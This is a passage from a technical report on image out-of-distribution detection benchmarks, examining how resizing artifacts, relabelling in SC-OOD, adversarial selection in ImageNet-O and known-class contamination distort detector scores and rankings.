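With CIFAR-10 as ID data, changing only the interpolation lowers the score of MSP by about 0.02 and that of Gram matrices by about 0.08. Kim, Lee and Chung found drops of 0.034 and 0.152, respectively, from LSUN-resize to LSUN (FIX). The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that resizing accounts for at least half of the drop. The rest could come from using different photographs, or from noise in the released files that "nearest" interpolation does not fully reproduce.

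Detector rankings can change even between two sound test sets. *No True State-of-the-Art?* compared MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, and none won every time. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 12 pairs with the full training data, but on only 3 with a tenth of it. A reversal between LSUN-resize and LSUN (FIX) is therefore weak evidence of a fault on its own. Anirudh and Thiagarajan's experiment is stronger evidence because the order changes even though the photographs are identical. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the energy score beats MSP on the aliased images but loses to it under all three smoothing filters.

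Kim, Koo and Hwang concluded that published results on LSUN-resize are "greatly overestimated". Their example is the Mahalanobis score, which has a published AUROC of 0.982 for CIFAR-100 against LSUN-resize. It got only 0.518 on their rebuilt LSUN set of 4,000 images, so they dropped it from their comparison. That example overstates the effect of resizing, because they also used only 40 of the CIFAR-100 classes and trained on only 18,000 images. Kim, Lee and Chung kept all 100 classes and got 0.677, which is still far below the published 0.982.

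Kim, Koo and Hwang also warn that nobody can remove every difference between two image collections, so they add an OOD set from the same collection as the ID data, consisting of the other 60 classes of CIFAR-100. Compared with MSP on an ordinary classifier, Outlier Exposure, which trains on extra OOD images, raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.869 on the rebuilt LSUN set but lowered it from 0.722 to 0.711 on the 60 classes. Scenes may be easier to tell from CIFAR objects than other CIFAR objects are. But part of the gain on LSUN could also come from a remaining difference between the collections, and only the test within CIFAR-100 rules that out.

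### Relabelling as well as resizing

Proper resizing does not fix the problem of OOD photographs that show ID classes. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) addressed both faults with a benchmark called SC-OOD. They resized the OOD images with bilinear interpolation and then reviewed them in two steps.

The first step dealt with categorical contamination, where a whole source class is the same as an ID class or part of one. For example, Tiny ImageNet has three cat classes and six dog classes, and cat and dog are both CIFAR-10 classes. The second step required people to look at the images and dealt with incidental contamination, where an image from a valid OOD class also shows an ID object, such as a dog in a bucket. In both cases, Yang and colleagues moved the images to the ID side instead of deleting them.

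| Source | Images | Moved to ID for CIFAR-10 | Moved to ID for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 | 2,502 |
| LSUN | 10,000 | 2 | 2,429 |
| Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 | 2,727 |

Textures, SVHN and the CIFAR dataset not used as ID data stay entirely OOD. The paper's main text calls the Tiny ImageNet images test images, but according to its appendix, they come from the validation set, which has public labels.

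The LSUN row shows that a rebuilt set can be suitable for one classifier but not for another. LSUN's ten scenes include bridges, bedrooms and dining rooms, and CIFAR-100 has classes for bridges, beds, chairs and tables, although Kim, Koo and Hwang compared class names and found no overlap. LSUN (FIX) uses the same ten scenes, so it also overlaps with CIFAR-100. ImageNet (FIX) does too, because Tack and colleagues removed only the overlap with CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-30 also contains tanks, digital clocks and dial telephones, which match CIFAR-100 classes. In Kim, Lee and Chung's tests, FPR95 for CIFAR-100 on LSUN (FIX) was high, at 84% to 89%, but these figures count as errors some images that the detectors were right to accept.

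For CIFAR-10, LSUN is the more useful case because only two images were moved, so relabelling can hardly affect the score. Outlier Exposure had an FPR95 of 58.0% on the rebuilt set. *LoD* reports 0.33% for the old files. The training may also differ, so resizing may not explain the whole gap. But a near-zero FPR95 on LSUN-resize is not evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar scenes.

### Separating the changes

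The best-known result from SC-OOD is that ODIN's FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet rises from 0.46% to 55.0% with CIFAR-10 as ID data. Yang and colleagues make the changes one at a time in their appendix, and relabelling has the smallest effect on ODIN's FPR95. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| Tiny ImageNet images | ODIN | Energy | MCD | UDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, nearest | 0.46 | 1.56 | 0.01 | 12.3 |
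| Validation set, nearest | 14.3 | 22.8 | 59.1 | 18.3 |
| Validation set, bilinear | 49.9 | 45.6 | 61.5 | 43.7 |
| Validation set, bilinear, relabelled | 55.0 | 50.6 | 68.6 | 48.3 |

MCD stands for maximum classifier discrepancy. UDG, Yang and colleagues' own method, trains on CIFAR-10 together with unlabelled Tiny ImageNet images and groups all the images by similarity. If more than 80% of a group belongs to one CIFAR-10 class, UDG treats the unlabelled images in that group as members of that class.

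Of ODIN's 54.5-point rise, 13.8 points come from changing the image set, 35.6 from changing the interpolation and 5.1 from relabelling. Making the changes in a different order could give a different split. For the energy score, changing the image set and changing the interpolation matter about equally.

The size of the first step is surprising, because the validation images come from the same 200 classes and Yang and colleagues describe both sets as resized with "nearest". The tests of MCD used its released model, which had probably been trained on the old test images, and this would explain its 0.01% on that set. ODIN's settings could also have been tuned on images from the old set. If the old files weren't made with "nearest", this step also includes a change of processing.

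By FPR95, the final order of the four methods is the reverse of the original order. Relabelling did not cause the reversal, since the order is already reversed in the third row. UDG ranks first, but unlike ODIN and the energy score, it was trained on images from Tiny ImageNet, which is also the source of the OOD test images.

Relabelling raises FPR95 for all four methods because the 1,207 images it moves to the ID side lower the threshold. This outweighs any reduction in false alarms from taking those images off the OOD side. With 11,207 ID images, the detector can reject 5%, or 560. Suppose the old threshold rejects 500 CIFAR-10 images and 400 of the relabelled ones. The threshold then has to drop until another 340 ID images pass, which lets more OOD images pass too. AUROC does not use a threshold, and ODIN's rises slightly in this step, from 0.883 to 0.888.

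The relabelling counts also give a check on the old results. An FPR95 of 0.46% means that ODIN accepted 46 of the 10,000 images in the old set. If that set contains CIFAR-10 classes at the same rate as the validation set, about 1,200 of its images show one. Even if all 46 accepted images were among these, ODIN accepted less than 4% of them, at a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. ODIN was therefore separating the two datasets regardless of which classes their images showed.

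Later results on SC-OOD leave plenty of room for improvement. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, UDG has an average FPR95 of 36.2% over the six OOD sets. Anirudh and Thiagarajan's AMP reached 36.8% without extra images, and with CIFAR-100 as ID data it did better than UDG (70.3% against 75.5%). Among the simpler scores, ODIN does better than MSP on FPR95 (52.0% against 58.3%) but worse on AUROC (0.820 against 0.893).

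### Accepting known classes from another source

Moving images to the ID side means that a detector must now accept a dog image from Tiny ImageNet as readily as one from CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues argue that this is what users need. A detector that separates CIFAR cars from ImageNet cars has learned to recognise a dataset, and in a self-driving car it would reject ordinary vehicles because a different camera photographed them. They call the difference between the two sources negligible and define the "distribution" in out-of-distribution by class alone. This report uses the same definition of ID, so the moved images are clearly ID.

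The classifier is, however, less accurate on the added images. Yang and colleagues' ResNet-18 gets 9,502 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images right (95.02%). With the 1,207 Tiny ImageNet images added, its accuracy is 92.54%, or about 10,371 of 11,207. It therefore gets only about 869 of the added images right, or 72%. The same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives 41% on the 2,502 added images. If a detector is meant to filter out answers that are likely to be wrong, it is reasonable for it to reject many of these images.

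Researchers also disagree about whether a change in appearance should count as OOD. Anirudh and Thiagarajan test AMP on SC-OOD, where a detector should accept images of known classes from other sources. In the same paper, they treat heavily blurred ImageNet photographs as OOD and report an AUROC of 0.991 for telling them from the sharp originals. Both goals are legitimate, but a detector that rejects any image from an unfamiliar source will do well on the second test and badly on the first.

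Another, practical objection is that someone deploying a CIFAR-10 classifier would normally set the threshold on CIFAR-10 images, because those are the ID images they have. SC-OOD uses a mixture that includes images from the same source as the OOD set, so its FPR95 depends partly on how well the classifier performs on images from a new source.

One solution is to report two numbers. The first is FPR95 on the 8,793 images that remain after the 1,207 are removed from the OOD side, with the threshold set on CIFAR-10 alone. The second is the share of the 1,207 moved images that the detector accepts. A detector that relies on the source of an image would have a low FPR95, but its low acceptance rate on the moved images would reveal that reliance.

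## Testing on images chosen to fool one model: ImageNet-O

Resizing traces make a test set too easy, whereas ImageNet-O is too hard because Hendrycks and colleagues chose images that fooled one network, a ResNet-50.

### How Hendrycks and colleagues built it

ImageNet-O was designed to contain OOD images that resemble ImageNet photographs in everything but their classes, unlike the textures, scenes and synthetic blobs of earlier tests. It was also meant to exclude images that a network can handle through a shortcut, such as a background that usually goes with a certain class.

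1. They chose 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes to serve as ID data, covering most of the broad categories in the full list.
2. They took ImageNet-22K, which most later papers call ImageNet-21K, and deleted the ImageNet-1K classes. Both collections come from the same collecting process, so the remaining images should differ from the ID images mainly in content.
3. They ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining images and kept those with a high MSP score.
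4. They picked out clear, good-quality images by hand, which left 2,000.

The paper calls the required confidence "high" and gives no cut-off. Graduate students did the manual work on this set and its companion, ImageNet-A, over several months. They memorised the class names to spot images showing more than one class. One of the OOD classes is T-Rex, which looks much like the known class triceratops.

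The third step can raise the share of ID images, because the network's confident predictions are sometimes correct. Suppose 10% of the candidates show a known class, and the ResNet-50 is confident on half of those but on only a tenth of the OOD images. Out of 1,000 candidates, the filter keeps 50 ID images and 90 OOD images, so the share of ID images rises from 10% to 36%. The manual step then has to remove the ID images, and it missed some. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known classes in 20.2% of the ImageNet-O images they sampled.

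### The original scores

Hendrycks and colleagues measured performance by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, with OOD as the positive class. Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and AUPR averages it over all thresholds. A detector that flags images at random gets a precision equal to the share of OOD images in the test. The test has 2,000 OOD images and 10,000 ID images (50 validation photographs for each of the 200 classes), so chance level is 2,000/12,000, or 16.67%.

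These are their MSP results, for networks from 2021 and earlier.

| Network | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 20.5% |
| Res2Net-152 | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 24.8% |

The first three are slightly below chance, so their confidence did not help distinguish OOD images from ID ones. Three other detection methods did no better than MSP: an extra network branch trained to estimate confidence got 14.3%, rotation prediction matched MSP at 16.2%, and the largest logit was slightly worse than MSP across more than ten networks. Hendrycks and colleagues left out ODIN because it needs tuning on OOD data, and they did not report a Mahalanobis score.

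Pre-training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K raised its AUPR to 21.9%, but ImageNet-21K contains the ImageNet-O images. The paper therefore recommends training only on the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes and warns that the test otherwise becomes trivial. Many later results still come from models trained on additional data.

Later papers mostly use all of ImageNet-1K as ID data and report AUROC or FPR95. AUPR measured on this larger ID set cannot be compared with the old values, because with 50,000 ID images and 2,000 ImageNet-O images, chance level falls to 3.8%.

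### Why the filter penalises one network

A simple model separates what the filter finds in the images from what it finds in the ResNet-50. Write the confidence of network $m$ on an OOD image $x$ as

$$c_m(x) = s(x) + u_m(x),$$

where $s$ is a part that all networks share and $u_m$ is the network's own part, which averages zero over all candidates. A photograph of a T-Rex has a high $s$ for classifiers that know triceratops. The own part comes from accidents of architecture and training. The filter looks only at the sum, so it favours images with a high shared part and also images on which the ResNet-50's own part happens to be high.

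Suppose the shared part is 30, 50 or 70 percentage points, the own part is −20, 0 or +20, and all nine combinations are equally common. The filter keeps an image if network A's confidence is at least 70. Three combinations pass: 50 + 20, 70 + 0 and 70 + 20. Network B is as good as A, but its own part is independent of A's. Network C is like B but 10 points more confident on every OOD image, which makes it worse. All three networks accept an image as ID if their confidence is at least 55.

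| Network | Mean confidence, all candidates | Mean confidence, kept images | Accepted, all candidates | Accepted, kept images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (did the filtering) | 50 | 76.7 | 33% | 100% |
| B (equally good) | 50 | 63.3 | 33% | 56% |
| C (worse) | 60 | 73.3 | 67% | 89% |

On fresh images with the same mix of shared parts as the kept ones, A would accept 56%, as B would. The other 44 points of A's error rate come from the selection. The selection also makes the ranking wrong, since C accepts twice as many of the candidates as A but has a lower error rate on the kept images.

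If both parts follow normal distributions, the expected confidence of B given A's is

$$E[c_B \mid c_A] = \mu + \rho\,(c_A - \mu), \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(u)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over all candidates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two networks. In the example $\rho$ is 0.5, so the filter raises B's mean by 13.3 points, half of A's 26.7. In practice $\rho$ depends on the pair. Two convolutional networks probably have more quirks in common than a convolutional network and a transformer do, so the penalty should extend in weaker form to everything that resembles a ResNet-50.

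The same calculation is a reason not to use ImageNet-O to measure improvements to the original ResNet-50. Replacing A with the equally good B cuts the error rate from 100% to 56%. Almost any change that alters which images the network gets wrong, including plain retraining, would look like progress.

### Why it also penalises confidence scores

The filter selected images by one network's softmax confidence, so it affects detector scores differently even when they use the same network. A ResNet-50 computes its 1,000 logits from 2,048 features, so at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on the logits. An unfamiliar image can differ from the training images along those directions and still get a high-confidence prediction. MSP and the energy score cannot detect such a difference, but the Mahalanobis score can. The filter removed OOD images with low confidence and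 did not select on features in these directions, so it removed many of the images that MSP would have detected and fewer of those that only a feature score would detect.

If this is right, MSP's performance should drop more than that of feature scores when the test moves from an unfiltered set to ImageNet-O. Wang and colleagues published results for such a comparison in 2022, using their own set, OpenImage-O, whose images were not selected for high confidence. BiT is a variant of ResNet trained on ImageNet-1K, and the ViT is a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. "Residual" is the feature part of ViM used alone. The values are AUROC.

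| Detector | BiT, OpenImage-O | BiT, ImageNet-O | ViT, OpenImage-O | ViT, ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.842 | 0.571 | 0.925 | 0.819 |
| Energy | 0.848 | 0.636 | 0.971 | 0.905 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.831 | 0.804 | 0.975 | 0.928 |
| Residual | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.927 | 0.882 |
| ViM | 0.915 | 0.839 | 0.976 | 0.926 |

With BiT, MSP falls by 0.270 and the energy score by 0.212, while the Mahalanobis score falls by 0.027 and the residual rises slightly. MSP goes from just ahead of Mahalanobis to far behind it. The pattern is the same but weaker with the ViT, where MSP falls by 0.107 and Mahalanobis by 0.047, as expected for a network less like a ResNet-50. A ResNet-50d, a close relative of the filtering network, has the largest MSP drop in the study, from 0.845 to 0.561.

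The two sets also differ in content, which weakens the comparison. On Textures, which nobody filtered by confidence, the Mahalanobis score beats MSP by 0.973 to 0.798 with BiT, so feature scores can have a large lead without adversarial selection. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found most feature scores well ahead of MSP with a pre-trained ViT on NINCO, their hand-checked test set. The filter probably explains part of the gap on ImageNet-O, but we can't tell how much from these results. An experiment could measure this by drawing two samples from the same ImageNet-21K classes, filtering only one with a ResNet-50, and comparing how much worse each score does on the filtered sample.

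An earlier comparison is also inconclusive. Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, tested MSP, ODIN, the energy score and normalizing flows, which are generative models that estimate how probable an image is. They left out the Mahalanobis score because computing it over the full ImageNet training set took too much computing power. ODIN performed best, with an AUROC of 0.822 on a ResNet-152, but they chose the network and settings by their scores on ImageNet-O itself. When Wang and colleagues tested ODIN with BiT, it reached only 0.630. The networks differ, so tuning may account for only some of the gap.

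Srivastava and colleagues tested the other two methods with Tiny ImageNet as the ID data instead. They got an AUROC of 0.704 for the energy score and about 0.78 for a basic flow model working on 32×32 images. Two changes meant to make the flow rely less on local pixel patterns lowered its AUROC to 0.74 and then 0.70. The drop would make sense if the basic model had been detecting processing differences between the two collections, but nobody has checked.

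### ResNet-50 among 525 networks

The best evidence that the filter selects images that are especially hard for its own network comes from Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*. They tested 525 publicly available ImageNet-1K classifiers on ImageNet-O, using MSP as the score. ResNet-50 came last, although many of the others did quite well. It is an ordinary network, and its accuracy gives no reason to expect last place.

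In Hendrycks and colleagues' table, however, five networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-18, have a lower AUPR than ResNet-50. This is probably because Hendrycks and colleagues had trained that ResNet-50 from scratch, so it was not the network used to select the images. Galil and colleagues used pretrained weights from two public collections, which may well have included the network used for selection. If so, much of the effect specific to ResNet-50 comes from one training run and disappears when someone trains the same architecture again. The two papers also use different metrics, so this remains a guess. Running both sets of weights through the same test would settle it.

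### Setting the difficulty separately for each model

Galil and colleagues object to ImageNet-O on two grounds. It has a single level of difficulty, and a single network with a single score defined that level. Their alternative builds a new benchmark for every combination of network and score:

1. Start from the ImageNet-21K classes that are not in ImageNet-1K. Remove classes that contain a known class or fall under one, classes that usually appear together with a known object (such as pool table, because pool ball is a known class), and duplicates.
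2. Take 200 images from each remaining class. Use 150 to estimate difficulty and set 50 aside for testing.
3. Average the detector's score over the 150 images. A high average means that the detector tends to mistake the class for a known one.
4. Sort the classes by this average and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list.
5. Pick eleven windows, from the easiest (level 0) through the median (level 5) to the hardest (level 10), and calculate AUROC on the 50 test images of each class.

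With 10,000 usable classes, for example, there would be 9,001 windows. Level 0 would be the first and level 10 the last.

ImageNet-O tests the ResNet-50 on the same images that fooled it. Galil and colleagues remove the resulting bias at the level of single photographs by choosing whole classes on one group of images and testing on another, so a lucky or unlucky photograph affects only the choice of classes. If confidence varies within a class with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average of 150 images has a standard error of $30/\sqrt{150}$, or about 2.4 points, so little of the class's apparent difficulty is due to chance.

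They also repeat the procedure for each score, because reusing the classes that are hardest for softmax might unfairly favour the other scores, just as ImageNet-O puts MSP at a disadvantage.

Switching from MSP to ODIN barely helps the best network, a large ViT, at level 0 (0.4%) but helps considerably at level 10 (9%). Networks rank almost identically at neighbouring middle levels, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between levels 5 and 6, but their rankings differ much more between levels 0 and 10, where the correlation is only 0.38. Most OOD classes appear at every level for at least one network, so which classes are hard depends heavily on the network. A few are hard for almost all networks. For example, every network in the study labelled more than half of the viceroy butterflies as monarchs, which viceroys closely resemble.

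The price is that two networks no longer take the same test. An AUROC of 0.80 at level 5 for one network and 0.75 for another could reflect different classes as much as different ability. Galil and colleagues answer with an argument about the hardest level. Let $Z$ be the hardest classes for network A and $K$ the hardest for network B, and suppose A scores higher on $Z$ than B does on $K$. No group is harder for A than $Z$, so

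$$\mathrm{AUROC}(A,K) \ge \mathrm{AUROC}(A,Z) > \mathrm{AUROC}(B,K),$$

and A beats B on the same classes $K$. A mirror argument works for level 0, but there is none for the levels in between.

The conclusion also doesn't imply that A is better overall. For example, if A has an AUROC of 0.60 on $Z$ and 0.70 on $K$, while B has 0.80 on $Z$ and 0.55 on $K$, the premise holds and A scores 0.15 higher on $K$, but B scores 0.20 higher on $Z$.

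The first inequality is not guaranteed either, because the procedure ranks classes by mean score, and the group with the highest mean need not have the lowest AUROC. If all ID images score 0.9, a group of OOD images that all score 0.8 has an AUROC of 1. Another group, with half its images at 0.95 and half at 0.1, has a lower mean of 0.525, but its AUROC is only 0.5. A direct comparison requires running both networks on both lists of classes and reporting all four numbers.

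### Results as of September 2026

ImageNet-O was once close to impossible for detectors, but *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports an FPR95 as low as 18.0% on it. The paper tests eight classifiers with 21 detectors each. The best result comes from EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, with Mahalanobis++, which scales the features to length one before computing the Mahalanobis score. The table gives each network's best FPR95, in percent. ImageNet-OOD is another set of ImageNet-21K images, collected without selecting for a network's mistakes.

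| Network | Training includes ImageNet-21K labels | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-OOD | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 69.2 | 64.1 | 59.4 |
| SwinV2-B | Yes | 38.4 | 36.5 | 32.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 32.8 | 35.5 | 26.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | Yes | 31.9 | 33.5 | 24.2 |
| DINOv2-g | No | 30.6 | 40.7 | 29.3 |
| DINOv3-7B | No | 30.6 | 38.4 | 18.1 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | Yes | 22.7 | 25.7 | 17.0 |
| EVA02-L | Yes | 18.0 | 18.8 | 16.9 |

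For six of the eight networks, ImageNet-O is now easier than ImageNet-OOD. ResNet-50 and SwinV2-B are the exceptions, and the difference is larger for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 is the weakest network on all three sets, which partly explains its last place on ImageNet-O. But it trails the average of the other seven by 40 points on ImageNet-O, compared with 31 on ImageNet-OOD and 36 on NINCO. Letting each network use its best detector probably understates the filter's effect, since the filter worsens MSP's results most.

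The 18.0% is the best of 21 results on the test set itself, so it is slightly optimistic as a forecast for any one detector chosen in advance. EVA02-L was also trained on labelled ImageNet-21K images, which Hendrycks and colleagues advised against. Without those labels, the best result is 30.6%. How much the labels help is uncertain. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no clear sign that pre-training on ImageNet-21K gives an extra advantage on OOD classes that appear in it, but their test set is not made up of the training images themselves.

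The filter seems to make no difference for vision-language models, which compare an image with the names of the known classes and have little in common with a ResNet-50. Rozumnyi and colleagues report that a basic score from this comparison, averaged over eight such models, has an FPR95 of 60.8% on ImageNet-O, 60.9% on NINCO and 65.7% on ImageNet-OOD.

### What ImageNet-O is still good for

The argument for adversarial selection is that easy images dominate an ordinary test set, so a detector can have a good average score and still fail on every image of some particular kind. Filtering finds those images. Hendrycks and colleagues also show that different networks share many of the failures. ImageNet-A consists of photographs of known classes that two ResNet-50s misclassified. Those two networks score 0% by construction, and a newly trained ResNet-50 scores 2.2%. DeiT-base scores 28.2%, whereas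 ordinary classifiers score about 90% or more on normal photographs of the same classes. The shared part in the model above is therefore large.

This justifies using ImageNet-O to find out what kinds of unfamiliar image a detector accepts, once someone has checked that those images are OOD. ImageNet-O is also a reasonable stress test for a network unlike ResNet-50, where a high FPR95 is a reason to look at the accepted images.

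FPR95 on ImageNet-O cannot be read as an error rate, because the set contains only images the network failed on and would look the same whether it failed on 1% of the candidates or half of them. "Natural Adversarial Examples" reports that for ImageNet-A, for example, 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs (11%) survived the filter. It gives no such count for ImageNet-O.

ImageNet-O also cannot fairly rank ResNet-50 against other networks, or MSP against feature scores. Averaging its results with those from other sets carries the bias into the overall ranking. In Wang and colleagues' BiT results, the Mahalanobis score ranks second of nine detectors, with a mean AUROC of 0.866 over four test sets, ahead of ReAct (an energy score with clipped features) at 0.845. Without ImageNet-O, Mahalanobis drops to fourth with 0.887, behind ReAct at 0.903. ViM stays first, but its lead over the runner-up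 shrinks from 0.043 to 0.029.

Researchers differ on whether to use ImageNet-O. Zhang and colleagues use SSB-hard and NINCO for the harder half of their ImageNet-1K benchmark, but *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still describes ImageNet-O as "a valuable benchmark". A paper that includes ImageNet-O should report those results separately from the average and say whether the network's training data included ImageNet-21K.

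## Auditing ImageNet-scale test sets for objects of known classes

ImageNet-O still contains objects of known classes, despite months of sorting by hand. These objects are easy to miss because the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K include T-shirts, plates, poles and many other everyday things that appear in photographs of something else, and few people can keep 1,000 class names in mind. In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured how many images in the common OOD sets show one of these classes, and found rates from 2.5% to 59.5%.

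### The audit and its results

The procedure needs no detector, only people who know the classes:

1. Draw 400 images at random from the test set.
2. Look at each image for objects from any of the 1,000 classes, in the background as well as the foreground.
3. Mark the image as ID, OOD or unclear.
4. Leave out the unclear images and divide the number of ID images by the number of ID and OOD images together.

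| Test set | How its makers chose the images | Share showing a known class |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant classes, chosen by name | 2.5% |
| OpenImage-O | Each image checked by people | 4.9% |
| Textures, 43 patterns | Four overlapping patterns removed | 20.0% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-1K classes removed, then sorted by hand | 20.2% |
| Textures, all 47 patterns | Whole texture dataset | 25.6% |
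| 360OpenSetClasses | 360 classes in the 2010 ImageNet contest but not the 2012 one | 26.9% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 1,000 random ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1K | 32.1% |
| COOD (Galil and colleagues) | ImageNet-21K images, filtered by class | 38.2% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes close to the known ones in WordNet | 41.6% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes far from the known ones in WordNet | 53.4% |
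| Species | 1,316 species absent from ImageNet-21K | 57.0% |
| Places | 50 scene classes, chosen by name | 59.5% |

If class names were a reliable guide, Species would have been among the cleanest sets, because its classes were chosen from outside ImageNet-21K, which includes all the ImageNet-1K classes. The plants are the exception among the sets chosen by name, probably in part because a photograph of a wild plant rarely includes a plate or a T-shirt.

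A sample of 400 is large enough to show that a set has a serious problem. The standard error of a rate $p$ measured on $n$ images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. In the Places sample, 6.7% of the images were unclear, the highest share for any set, which leaves about 373. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.595 \times 0.405}{373}} \approx 0.025,$$

or 2.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 54.5% to 64.5%. For ImageNet-O, with $n$ taken as 400, the standard error is 2.0 points and the interval is roughly 16% to 24%. (The true interval is a little narrower, because 400 images are a fifth of the whole set.)

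Neighbouring rows in the table could therefore be in the wrong order. For example, Places and Species differ by 2.5 points, but the standard error of the difference is about 3.5. The 11.8-point gap between the two halves of SSB is too large to be chance.

The unclear images also add some uncertainty, but not enough to change the conclusion about Places. About 222 of the Places images showed a known class and about 27 were unclear. The share showing a known class is 55.5% if all the unclear images count as OOD and 62.3% if they all count as ID.

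### Whole classes and stray objects

Places has several cases of categorical contamination, in which a whole source class is ID. "Hayfield" overlaps with the ImageNet-1K class hay, "cornfield" with corn, and "lagoon" with seashore and lakeshore. Photographs labelled "underwater" mostly show coral reefs or scuba divers, both of which are known classes. Fungi, the largest group in Species, largely coincide with the class mushroom. ImageNet-O has pickles, which fall under the class cucumber, and SSB has rainbow lorikeets, which fall under lorikeet.

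Textures also has incidental contamination from stray objects. Most striped things are not zebras, so "striped" is a legitimate OOD class, but some of its photographs show a zebra. A photograph of a table knife may include a plate. Another of the audit's examples is a photograph labelled as a flying fox, a large bat that is not among the known classes, with oranges in the background.

An auditor can keep or remove the whole "hayfield" class with one decision, but has to check the striped photographs one by one to find those that show zebras.

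Textures gives a rough idea of how much each kind contributes. Wang and colleagues had already removed the four patterns that match known classes (bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled), each with 120 images, or 480 of the 5,640 in total. At a rate of 25.6%, the full set contains about 1,444 ID images. If all 480 removed images were ID, 964 would remain among 5,160, or 18.7%. Bitterwolf and colleagues found 20.0%, which is within sampling error. About a third of the contamination in Textures was therefore categorical.

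### Why filtering by class name fails

All five audited sets drawn from ImageNet-21K exclude the entries for the 1,000 known classes, but 20% to 53% of their images still show a known class. This happens even though filtering by name seems easier for ImageNet than for other collections, because its classes are entries in the WordNet tree, each of which groups words that share a meaning.

Test sets drawn from ImageNet-21K can contain objects of known classes partly because removing the ImageNet-1K classes leaves their ancestors and descendants in place. No ImageNet-1K class is an ancestor of another, but ImageNet-21K has classes above and below them. For example, ImageNet-O includes "pastry dough", which is a kind of dough, a known class. The broader class "frozen dessert" also overlaps with a known class because it includes ice cream. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) give both examples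 in *ImageNet-OOD*, and they removed every ancestor and descendant of a known class when they built their own test set.

That still leaves overlaps between entries that WordNet does not link. Pictures of "police dog" mostly show German shepherds, a known class, but the entry is neither above nor below any other dog class. "Alley cat" has the same problem with the cat classes. Yang and colleagues found the links for living things so unreliable that they discarded everything under "organism". Their example is "herbivore", which contains pictures of cattle although WordNet does not place cattle under it.

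A complete tree would not be enough either, because some different things look the same in photographs. People can hardly tell a viola from a violin without seeing them side by side, so violins end up among the pictures labelled viola. Many pictures of "basin", in the landscape sense, could pass for the known class lakeside. An aqualung is diving equipment and a scuba diver is a person, so the two entries are far apart in WordNet, yet nearly every picture of either shows a diver wearing an aqualung.

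Distance in the tree seems to give little protection, since SSB-easy has a higher contamination rate than SSB-hard.

Labels from outside ImageNet often have no place in the tree. The Species set includes a mushroom whose name begins with "agaric", and agaric is an ImageNet-1K class. Exact string matching would miss this overlap. A search for shared words would find it, but would miss the overlap between "hayfield" and "hay" unless it also matched parts of words.

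People can compare classes by looking at example pictures. After removing the relatives of known classes and all organisms, Yang and colleagues still had 5,074 candidate classes. Comparing each with the 1,000 known classes would have taken 5,074,000 comparisons, which they judged infeasible. They instead compared each known class only with its sisters in WordNet (the classes that share a direct parent with it), which took 13,831 comparisons. This assumes that confusing pairs are close together in the tree, but their own aqualung example is an exception.

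Comparing classes cannot reveal a stray plate or T-shirt in an image, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also reviewed the individual images. They conclude that a clean and difficult test set always needs a manual check. Software that could reliably filter the images would already have solved the problem the test set is meant to pose.

### Rules to fix before looking

Two people can see the same things in a photograph and still disagree about whether it is ID. An auditor therefore needs written rules that at least define each class name and cover partly visible objects, very small objects and imitations.

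The keywords for an ImageNet-1K class can differ in breadth. One class has the keywords "orangutan", "orang", "orangutang" and "Pongo pygmaeus", but the Latin name refers only to the Bornean species, so a photograph of a Sumatran orangutan fits only the first three. Bitterwolf and colleagues do not accept such a photograph as OOD, because a detector would be right to treat it as in-distribution. They don't count it as a fault in an existing test set either. Their audit marks an image that fits only some of a class's keywords as unclear and excludes it from the calculation. This rule favours the older datasets, so the published rates err on the low side in this respect.

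Some objects resemble a known class but clearly fall outside it. The researchers ruled, for example, that a northern elephant seal is not a sea lion, partly because sea lions have external ears and elephant seals don't. They based such decisions on WordNet definitions, dictionaries and the labels of the source dataset, and consulted references such as Wikipedia for difficult cases.

A class's name can also differ from what its pictures show. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) describes relabelling all 50,000 ImageNet-1K validation images, a project called ReImageNet. The annotators studied each class before labelling it and found that the original names often misrepresent the pictures, so they rewrote names and definitions. An auditor has to decide whether to follow the original name or the pictures. A classifier learned from the pictures, which is an argument for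 at least treating an image as unclear when the name and the pictures disagree.

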